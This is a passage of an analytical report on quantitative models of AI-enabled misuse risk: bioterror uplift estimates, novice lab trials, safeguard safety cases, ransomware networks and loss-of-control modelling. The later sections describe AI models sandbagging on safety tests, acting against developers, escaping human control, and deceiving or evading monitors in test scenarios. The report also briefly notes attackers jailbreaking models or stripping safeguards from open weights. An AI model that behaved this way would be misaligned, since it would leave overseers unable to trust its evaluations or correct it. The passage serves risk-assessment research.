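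The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about the chances of laboratory success. Some doubted that even a biology PhD could make a virus outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could learn from online resources. The estimate also depends on how long people persist. In Righetti's survey data, people willing to work for at least a year account for 63% of science graduates' chances of success, but he estimates that only about 8% of those who spend a month would continue that long. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most give up.

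The weakest input is the share of capable people who would try. Righetti approached it in several ways:

- Public records contain about two cases in 30 years of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic if they could. This gives a rate of about 0.01 per million people per year.
- Attempts to assassinate American presidents, a kind of violence he considers more common but better recorded, give about 0.1 per million.
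- Multiplying the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share who act violently on such beliefs gives 0.00002 to 0.01 per million.
- Survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti suspected that some participants had misread the question.

Righetti settled on 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.3 for biology PhDs. If these rates and the one for other adults apply to everyone in each group, two or three people worldwide already make a serious attempt each year, and nearly all fail. That is far more than the public record shows, but the record is surely incomplete, since police may not publicise plots they stop and many would-be attackers give up unnoticed. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of American cases involving the poison ricin was more than 30 times the public count, but applying that ratio to attempted epidemics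 would be a guess.

An appendix to the report gives a lower figure for non-experts of about one person in a billion per year, a thirtieth of the main model's rate for science graduates. If we use this figure for both groups without biology PhDs, and double it in the AI-assisted scenario as Righetti does, AI assistance raises the annual probability from 0.12% to only 0.28%. The lower figure barely changes the baseline, which depends mostly on PhDs, but it greatly reduces the estimated effect of AI, which depends on how many of the newly capable people want to cause an epidemic.

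Greater ability and greater willingness also reinforce each other in Righetti's simulations. Median expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000.

### The eleven reviewers

In spring 2025, Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates. He chose the experts for their differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Each participant read a draft of his reasoning, estimated the factors and gave final figures, which could differ from what the model implied. They then saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

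Each reviewer's figures consisted of a central estimate and a 90% interval. The table gives the median of each part across the reviewers.

| | Annual probability, baseline | Annual probability, with AI | Expected deaths, baseline | Expected deaths, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
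| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The experts' median probability triples, but their median estimate of expected deaths rises by only 40%. Each cell in the table is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not match any single expert's views.

The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's own figures, but this is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewers had seen his estimates and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen. Some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same factor didn't overlap. The reviewers also disagreed about the share of people who would try, the factor that adds most to the AI-assisted estimate after laboratory skill. Some declined to raise that share, and one called the change too speculative, but the median superforecaster put it about three times as high as Righetti did, even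 at baseline.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

Righetti's evidence for several factors came from a larger survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the results. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants in this survey did not see Righetti's estimates.

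In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated this for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of ability by early 2026. The median expert gave 0.3% at first and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

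The survey's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% are probabilities of different events. The survey included laboratory accidents and attackers of every kind, which raises the probability, but set a death threshold ten times as high, which lowers it. Righetti compares his AI-assisted scenario with the survey's nearest equivalent, where the estimate rises from 0.3% to about 2%. This is also close to his result, but the two estimates aren't independent because he used the same survey to set some of his inputs.

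Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast would now put the annual risk at 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group of forecasters, the median was again 0.3%, for a somewhat broader class of outbreak. The new group may have been less worried to begin with. Or people asked to imagine AI passing a difficult test may picture a world in which AI has also advanced in many other ways, and then react less when AI passes the test without those other advances.

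The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The main scenario also assumed that developers kept the most capable models closed, so that users couldn't download them and remove the protections.

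That would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The experts judged the package as a whole and didn't have to estimate how often each safeguard would stop an attacker. The scenario also assumes that the measures are in place, so the estimate doesn't account for how likely companies and governments are to adopt them.

### What have trials with novices found?

Righetti made his estimates before anyone had run a large public trial of AI help in a real laboratory. He was later a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports such a trial. The non-profit Active Site ran it with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the CSIS comparison drew on it. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and most had little experience of biology.

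The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help. They had to complete three core tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

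Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This is evidence against mid-2025 AI raising the completion rate by 10 points, but the interval doesn't exclude that gain by a wide margin because so few people in either group succeeded.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. Human cells were grown successfully by 69% of participants with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times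 as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after the trial, when the low completion rates had left the original tests with little statistical power.

If we put the 1.4-fold gain into Righetti's model for everyone without a biology PhD, and leave willingness unchanged, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to about 0.18%. With a 2.62-fold gain, the top of the interval, it rises to 0.23%. In Righetti's own scenario, science graduates' success rises elevenfold.

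The substitution is rough because the trial differs from the one in Righetti's threshold. Righetti's trial would last three months instead of eight weeks, use a virus as complex as influenza and include only people with science degrees. Its control group could also use AI from 2023. The internet-only group's 6.6% success rate is well above the model's 1%, partly because the tasks were easier and because the model counts people who would soon give up. We also don't know whether the gain would carry over from one task to another as a fixed 10 percentage points or as a fixed multiple.

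### Why did the AI help so little?

Computer-based trials from the same period found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult written and programming problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts took. The post *how to solve ai biosecurity* reports that Anthropic's trials, published in May 2025, found a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4, enough for the company to activate stronger safeguards.

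Both results also come from small groups. Zhang and colleagues had 57 participants, ten of whom did most of the written tests, and they note that some earlier trials had only eight to ten people.

The AI models in the computer-based and laboratory trials were of roughly the same generation, so the hands-on work probably explains the difference. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. The AI gave good step-by-step guidance for growing cells, but it was unreliable when participants needed to analyse genetic sequences and choose materials. Its users ordered materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to get the right ones.

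Some of the shortfall may be due to how novices use the AI. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. People who become better at using AI could gain more from the same model.

Forecasters had expected a bigger effect in the laboratory than Active Site found. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict Active Site's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

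| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' median was the furthest from the result, although it is imprecise because there were only 17 of them. They misjudged laboratory success, one of the factors for which Righetti had to rely on expert opinion.

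After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median answer was 0.7%, so a gain of 20 percentage points in success added 0.4 points to the original 0.3% estimate of annual risk. In Righetti's model, a gain of 10 points for science graduates adds about 0.3 points on its own, and 0.9 together with the other changes he assumes. Even 0.3 points is a larger increase in risk per point of success than the forecasters gave, perhaps because the trial's tasks were easier and the forecasters used a stricter definition of an outbreak.

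Neither the trial nor the computer-based study tested anything close to today's AI. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that newer models are becoming useful for more of the work, including solving problems in the laboratory. The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median prediction was that if Active Site repeated its trial, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The gain from AI in 2030 would then be well short of 10 percentage points, unless almost nobody succeeded with the internet alone. Similar forecasts have been wrong in both directions, too high for the 2025 laboratory trial and at least five years too late for the virology test.

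## How do safeguards, defenders and institutions enter the models?

Righetti's AI-assisted estimate assumes no new safeguards. SaferAI's cybercrime models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI and that potential victims defend themselves no better than before. Each model therefore estimates the harm if attackers gained a new tool and nobody responded.

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to AI models. Attackers can get this by bypassing the safeguards on a company's model or by modifying an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Even the leading models were still vulnerable in 2025, so the team judged that determined attackers could reach most capabilities. The team also assumed that defences stay fixed, because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

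Both reasons could expire. Companies can improve their safeguards, and defenders who adopt AI slowly still adopt it.

### The access factor

To represent safeguards, Murray and colleagues propose adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access to the relevant capabilities. They describe it as a multiplier. It has to multiply the uplift and not the total, because gangs attacked firms long before they had AI:

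yearly harm = baseline + access × (harm with full access − baseline)

The table applies this formula to ransomware against small firms. The top and bottom rows are the products of most likely values from SaferAI's model, and the access rates in the rows between them are invented.

| Gangs with access | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $245 million | $555 million |
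| 50% | $174 million | $329 million |
| 20% | $131 million | $193 million |
| 0% | $102 million | $102 million |

If we multiplied the total instead, 10% access to the stronger AI would give $56 million. Safeguards on an AI model would then appear to prevent almost half of the ransomware that existed without the model.

Analysts also need to apply the factor to whole gangs, not to each risk factor separately, because a gang with access gains on every risk factor at once and the gains multiply. If we separately halved the increases in the number of gangs, the attempts, the success rate and the damage, the total for the stronger AI would be $267 million instead of $329 million.

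The bottom row understates harm if gangs can fall back on a weaker AI. If open-weight models matched the best AI of October 2025 and every gang had one, perfect safeguards on the stronger AI would reduce harm to $245 million, not $102 million. With 20% access to the stronger AI, harm would be $307 million.

Access also depends on the whole market. If three companies offer equally capable AI models, and a gang has a 20% chance of getting unrestricted access to each, its chance of getting at least one is 49% if the three outcomes are independent. It stays at 20% if every method works on either all three models or none. A company that tests only its own safeguards can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

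### From safeguard tests to expected harm

A yes-or-no access factor doesn't account for attackers who are delayed but eventually get through. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure this delay and use it to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year.

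The argument covers novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The uplift model has these inputs:

- the number of attempts per year
- how long people are willing to spend on an attempt
- the damage from a successful attempt
- the chance of success after a given time, both without the AI and with a version that has no safeguards
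- the number of harmful requests that a person would make per day to the version without safeguards
- the extra time that safeguards impose, which the developer measures by paying testers to try to get past them

Specialists estimate most of these inputs, partly from tests of the AI's capabilities. The output is the expected yearly harm with the safeguarded AI, minus the harm without any AI. For each case the risk is:

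R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

Safeguards change only *p(t)*. If a person makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day, the work takes *r/Q* days without safeguards. Safeguards add *E(r)* days, for a total of *r/Q + E(r)*, but don't change the chance of success at the end. The formula for the case without AI appears to be misprinted, because it uses the success curve for the AI without safeguards. As printed, it would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards add any time.

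Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each success causes $10 million of damage, and safeguards double the time any task takes. These numbers are invented.

| Time before giving up | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 5% | 15% | 6% |
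| Expected successes | 100 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

Someone who spends six months with the safeguarded AI gets as far as someone who spends three months with the version without safeguards, so both succeed 2% of the time. Safeguards reduce the uplift from 3.7 successes to 0.4, or from $37 million a year to $4 million, because most people give up before the extra time makes a difference. An access factor of 11% would have the same effect, even though nobody in this example is locked out completely.

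The formula can also produce an impossible result. If safeguards added three months to every month of work, the expected number of successes would fall to 0.2, below the 0.8 expected without AI. But an attacker who found the AI that slow would stop using it, so the chance of success with AI should never be lower than the chance without it.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, but a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, so if news of a more capable AI encouraged more people to try, the model would leave out the extra attempts. Righetti, by contrast, assumed that better odds of success would double the share of non-specialists who try.

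### If safeguards fail after release

Far more people look for weaknesses once an AI is public, so the developer in the example keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. Risk rises gradually because people need time to finish their attempts, and it crosses the limit after about three months. The result depends on the example's numbers and on the assumption that the failure attracts no new attackers. A month would be too long for harm that takes only days to carry out.

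Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that very cautious inputs could cause false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

Measures outside the company affect other terms in the same formula. They can lower the damage per success, or the chance of success both with and without AI. In the invented example, harm with the safeguarded AI is $12 million a year, of which $8 million would occur without the AI. Perfect safeguards would remove the other $4 million, while a public measure that halved the damage per success would remove $6 million.

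### Patching, policing and insurance

The ransomware gangs in SaferAI's model get in through software flaws, often ones the software's maker has fixed but the victim hasn't patched. A patch protects the firms that install it, but criminals can also use it to find the flaw. According to a 2023 British government report that Murray and colleagues cite, a working attack is usually for sale or free on criminal forums within a week of the patch. A gang's success therefore depends largely on how fast firms install patches compared with how fast criminals exploit the flaws, and AI could speed up both. The model combines all of this into one number, a 60% chance of getting into the network.

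Police action can reduce the number of ransomware gangs, but some of their members start again elsewhere. In February 2024 police disrupted LockBit. The average payout to its affiliates fell from about $30,000 that year to about $5,000 in 2025. Meanwhile, one count of groups that publish lists of victims rose from 43 to 68, and a separate count of active groups rose from 68 to 95. More affiliates also began to work alone. A model with a single factor for the number of gangs could therefore show an increase after a successful police operation.

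Insurance mainly affects the damage factor. SaferAI's LLM-generated estimates include insurers' guidance among the reasons that victims pay or refuse ransoms, along with victims' finances, backups and company policy. In these estimates, better AI barely changes the payment rate. An insurer that required isolated backups could lower both payments and recovery costs, while one that readily reimbursed ransoms might encourage payment. Reimbursement itself doesn't reduce total harm, because it moves the cost from the victim to the insurer.

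Defenders can use AI too, and analysts could estimate their progress from scores on BountyBench's patching tasks. If every gang had the AI that solves every task, SaferAI's most likely values imply that there would be more gangs, more attempts and costlier attacks. Defenders would then have to hold the success rate to 2.4%, below the baseline's 6.4%, to keep yearly harm at $102 million.

Attackers can also change what they do. Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both encrypting files and stealing data, increasingly just steals data. SaferAI's model counts an attack as successful only if the gang does both, so it would exclude extortion by a gang that switched to theft alone. Murray and colleagues accept that modellers will have to keep revising their models, and retire some of them, as crime changes.

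### Why a Bayesian network has no loops

Many of these changes affect each other through profit. When more attacks succeed, crime becomes more profitable and more gangs form. The extra attacks push firms to improve their defences, which lowers the success rate and makes crime less attractive. An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent this feedback loop because its arrows can't form a cycle.

The restriction comes from how a network calculates probabilities. It multiplies one conditional probability for each variable to get the probability of any combination of events, and the results for all possible combinations have to add up to 1. Suppose two variables, "many gangs" and "high profits", each have a 90% chance of being true if the other is true and a 10% chance if the other is false. If we draw arrows in both directions and multiply, the four combinations come to 0.81, 0.81, 0.01 and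 0.01. These add up to 1.64, so they can't be the probabilities of the four combinations.

Defences can still be variables in a network without loops, as in Berkeley's phishing network. But a fixed variable for how quickly defenders adapt doesn't show what prompts them to adapt or how attackers react.

Dividing the model into time steps removes the loop. Profits in 2026 affect the number of gangs in 2027, which affects profits in 2027, and so on, so no arrow points back in time.

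For example, suppose AI doubles the success rate in the ransomware baseline from 6.4% to 12.8%. Suppose also that the number of gangs grows by half after any year in which more than 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that defenders cut the success rate by a quarter after any year in which harm exceeds the baseline. These two rules are invented. Each gang still makes 200 attempts a year and causes $0.8 million of damage per success.

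| Who responds | Gangs in year 3 | Success rate in year 3 | Harm in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 12.8% | $205 million |
| Only defenders | 10 | 7.2% | $115 million |
| Only gangs | 22.5 | 12.8% | $461 million |
| Both | 22.5 | 7.2% | $259 million |

A static model estimates $205 million in harm in all four cases. When both sides respond, the success rate is almost back to its old level by the third year, but harm is two and a half times the baseline. An analyst who tracked only the success rate would miss most of the increase in harm.

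System dynamics is another way to represent feedback. It tracks running totals, such as the number of active gangs and unpatched computers, and calculates what flows in and out of each. Agent-based models simulate individual gangs and firms that follow their own rules and react to one another.

All these methods need numbers that few people have measured, such as how many new gangs form when profits double. Murray and colleagues chose a static network because data were scarce and they were looking only one year ahead. The second reason is weaker, because if criminals can exploit a patch within a week, both sides can adapt many times in a year. Jackson and colleagues point out that defenders may even react while an attack is under way.

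The alternative is to keep each model static and replace it often. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

### The objection from terrorism research

Terrorism analysts had a similar argument long before anyone modelled AI misuse. After 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed bioterrorism with event trees, which assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices much as engineers assign them to valve failures. In 2008 a US National Academies committee objected, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, that terrorists are intelligent opponents who choose their actions to suit their goals. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems.

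Suppose analysts think a terrorist has an 80% chance of attacking the north port and a 20% chance of attacking the south port. An attack on an unguarded port would cost $100 million, and there is one guard, who would stop any attack at the port where they are posted. If the guard goes to the north port, the expected loss appears to fall to $20 million. But if the terrorist sees the guard and goes south, the loss is $100 million, even though the 80% may have been a good estimate before the guard was posted.

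In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued that even well-calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because the attacker may have different information. A terrorist who has studied a target may know that an attack would work when the experts think it probably wouldn't. Brown and Cox recommended looking for defences that perform reasonably well across many possible attacks, instead of the defence that is best under one set of probabilities.

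Other researchers defended the use of probabilities. Barry Ezell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), argued that defenders can still use a probability to express their uncertainty about what an attacker will choose, and that models of the attacker's decisions can help set that probability. Gregory Parnell and colleagues built such a model in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010). In their model, the defender invests first, the attacker picks the best remaining option, and the defender then responds, with chance determining whether each step works.

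These replies answer much of the objection, but they require analysts to know what attackers want and can observe. Real attackers also make mistakes, so a model that assumes they always choose the best option may overstate the danger.

The objection weakens forecasts of what a new defence would achieve more than it weakens estimates of current ransomware losses. The baseline describes many gangs that have already adapted to the defences they face. If firms stopped gangs from exploiting software flaws, the gangs would adapt again, and the old success rates would no longer apply. Evidence about a lone attacker planning an epidemic is much weaker, because there is no record of past attackers adapting to safeguards.

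### What fixed policies hide

SaferAI's Shapley values divide the uplift among the risk model's four factors. A developer's decision to release an AI model and a government's decision about police funding can't receive a share, because neither varies in the risk model. A reader could conclude that the extra harm comes only from criminals and the AI's abilities, even though people in companies and governments could have prevented some of it.

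Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of institutions and the acceptable level of risk to policymakers. That makes sense for the acceptable level of risk, which is a question of values. But institutions affect how much harm occurs, so a forecast needs an assumption about what they will do.

Without a term for how people respond, the $555 million estimate describes a year in which every gang has the AI and nobody reacts. OpenAI reacted in 2026 by delaying parts of its work on Astra. If harm is lower than a model predicted after such a response, the model may have been wrong or the response may have worked. Developers can also loosen their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

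The ransom figures available in 2026 suggest that victims have adapted. According to Chainalysis, the share of victims who paid fell by more than half in 2025. Total payments fell by 8% even though attacks rose by about half, so gangs received roughly 39% less per attack. Sophos found a higher payment rate among a different set of victims, which is a reason for caution.

Refusing to pay makes crime less profitable, but the victim still has to cover the cost of recovery. That cost is the larger part of the damage and, according to Sophos, is still rising. Neither set of figures shows whether the attackers or the defenders used AI, so they can't be used to test SaferAI's assumption that attackers adopt it faster.

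## Can loss of control and manipulation be modelled this way?

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Researchers have quantified this risk, but their estimates depend on judgement far more than the ransomware estimates do. Manipulation means that an AI changes what people believe or do. Experiments measure this effect fairly well, but they don't measure the several steps between it and any harm.

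### What is missing?

Analysts can't model loss of control by multiplying a known yearly loss by an uplift. Loss of control has no historical analogues, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so it has no base rate (a past frequency to start from). A baseline without AI doesn't help, because there would be no AI to lose control of. SaferAI, by contrast, could start its ransomware model from known gangs, victims and payments. Righetti had no deliberate epidemics to count, but he could count biology graduates and study terrorist plots and natural epidemics.

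Researchers also disagree about what they should be modelling. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe pathways that range from an AI rapidly copying itself out of its developer's computers to people gradually losing their influence. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a researcher who modelled this risk for the British government in 2024, calls the concept "slippery". No catalogue like ATT&CK lists the steps in these pathways. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, developers' frameworks set no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so even the starting point is unclear.

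Tests may also understate the hazard, because an AI model may deliberately do badly on them. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause harm, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that the argument must allow for this behaviour, known as sandbagging.

As an invented example, suppose that one AI model in ten would act against its developers if it had the chance, and that harmless models always pass a test for this. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the probability only to about 8%. To measure the catch rate, developers would need dangerous models already identified in some other way.

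### A wider search for hazards

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to assess AI risk without historical data by adapting engineering methods used for nuclear reactors. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Their assessors work through a long list of an AI system's features and surroundings under four headings:

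- **Capabilities**, such as planning
- **Domain knowledge**, such as cybersecurity or biology
- **Affordances**, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet
- **Impact domains**, the parts of society or nature that it could damage

The assessors imagine each item at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They look for harm from competence, when an AI succeeds at something nobody wanted, and from incompetence, when it fails at something people relied on. More thorough assessments also examine combinations of items. For example, an AI that reasons well, knows about cybersecurity and has privileged access to a network could plan attacks that would be impossible without all three.

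The assessors then trace routes forwards from the AI's features and backwards from possible harms. SaferAI instead started from attacks that were already common, which would exclude loss of control. Tracing routes in both directions is a wider search, but it still depends on what assessors can imagine, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the examples they supply may narrow people's thinking.

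### From three probabilities to a risk level

To estimate the likelihood of a scenario, assessors split it into conditional steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified version:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The middle term suits a human attacker, but for loss of control it becomes the chance that the AI uses the capability against its operators' wishes.

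Consider an AI agent that maintains software for a national electricity grid. The probabilities below are invented and cover one year.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent is able to take over the grid's controls | 50% |
| It does so against instructions, if it is able to | 2% |
| At least 40,000 people die, if it does so | 3% |

The product is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Assessors record this as a likelihood band, here 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, but the severity bands are wider. Level 4 of 6 starts at 40,000 deaths and level 5 at 3.5 million. A lookup table converts the likelihood and severity bands into a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

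The bands make some disagreements unimportant. A colleague who puts the three steps at 40%, 2.5% and 5% gets 5 in 10,000, which is two-thirds higher than the first estimate. Both estimates fall in the same band, so neither assessor has to defend a precise figure that the evidence can't support.

The disadvantage is that large differences also disappear. A safeguard that halves the probability of the second step cuts the overall probability to 1.5 in 10,000, but the risk level stays at 5. The combination of bands in the example covers 4 to 3,500 expected deaths a year, and all combinations rated 5 together cover 0.2 to 5,000. A government couldn't use the rating to decide whether a safeguard was worth its cost.

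If the assessors know only the band for each step, the uncertainty multiplies. The three bands in the example are 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, so their product could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and the risk level could be 4, 5 or 6. When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk. The summary shows only the highest level among all the scenarios, so ten separate scenarios at level 5 look the same as one.

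A point estimate with a credible interval avoids these problems because analysts can add such estimates together and compare them with costs. But for loss of control, analysts have little basis for choosing the interval.

Assessors also need reliable examples to calibrate their sense of small probabilities, and at least one of the paper's examples is wrong. The paper puts the odds of throwing a double six three times in a row between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The odds are about 1 in 47,000, which is two bands lower.

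### A Bayesian network of catastrophe

One published Bayesian network, from 2022, estimates the chance that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. "Misaligned" means that its goals conflict with what people want. The network has 11 variables, and five of them have no arrows pointing to them:

| Starting variable | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
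| A workable design exists | 65% |
| The system it runs in gives it ways to cause a catastrophe | 20% |
| Its operators don't understand that system well enough | 40% |
| Its operators can't recognise its dangerous features | 50% |

These feed five more variables, which the author compares to the questions in a murder trial. The first three are whether the AGI has a motive (misaligned goals), the means (enough power) and an opportunity (the ability to escape human control). The fourth is whether the AGI exists, and the fifth is whether people have an incentive to build and deploy it. If the first four conditions hold, the chance of catastrophe is 95% with the incentive and 10% without it.

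The author ran the network 10,000 times for each year, drawing inputs from ranges. The probability of catastrophe came to 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 4.3 percentage points. If an AGI has been built, the probabilities are 5.3% and 11.2%.

The author, who specialises in modelling complex reasoning and disclaims expertise in AI, argues that forecasters who multiply a simple chain of probabilities overlook causes that several steps share. The author claims that the network gives the best possible conclusion from its stated assumptions, and labels several of those assumptions as placeholders for experts to improve.

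A simple comparison supports the point about shared causes. With the central value of every input, the network gives about 1.6% by 2070. If we multiply the overall probabilities of the five middle variables as if they were independent, then apply the same final step, we get about 0.5%. Four of those variables require a workable design, so the simple method lowers the estimate four times for the chance that there isn't one.

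But a better structure doesn't make the inputs more accurate. At the central values, the probability is 2.9% if operators can't recognise the AGI's dangerous features and 0.2% if they can. Most of this gap comes from the assumption that people who can see both misaligned goals and an ability to escape control have only a 1% chance of wanting the AGI. Commercial or military rivals might be much more willing to accept the danger. The author's ranges account for uncertain inputs, but not for missing variables or misplaced arrows.

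### Why SaferAI chose a more qualitative approach

Murray and colleagues designed their method to apply to loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyber and biological misuse, but they tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. SaferAI has since said it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control. It agreed with a critic that the problem is unlike nuclear safety, which relies much more on modelling. For cyberattacks, SaferAI thought it could still construct plausible routes to harm, using ATT&CK as one source.

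In earlier SaferAI work, Touzet and colleagues also accept that some risks suit numerical estimates while others need descriptive categories or rough scores. They found that all five safety-critical industries they studied combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want similar guarantees for the most severe AI risks, but developers can't yet provide them because they don't understand their models' inner workings well enough.

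System-safety analysis is one qualitative option, and Barrett and colleagues use a version called STPA. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, what information each controller acts on, and how that control could fail. This produces a list of weaknesses to fix, without probabilities. *Engineering a Safer World* also favours a systems approach, because safety depends on the whole arrangement of people and machines.

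### A loss-of-control score from 2026

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, take a middle course. They produce a number, but it is a score and not a probability:

score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

The three factors cover 13 traits, such as power-seeking, hacking ability and deception, which the team measured with 29 sets of tasks. Because the factors are multiplied together, a very capable AI model can still score low if it shows little sign of harmful motives.

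To check the score, the team wrote 400 test cases in which AI agents could pursue harmful goals in a contained simulation. An agent "failed" if it completed the harmful task and another AI model, GPT-4.1, didn't detect this. Across 13 AI models, the score and the average failure rate correlated at 0.84. With so few models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the team compared individual models on individual scenarios, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting where each will fail.

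The results support the view that capability alone is a poor measure of this risk. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their capabilities were similar. Both are well behind today's models.

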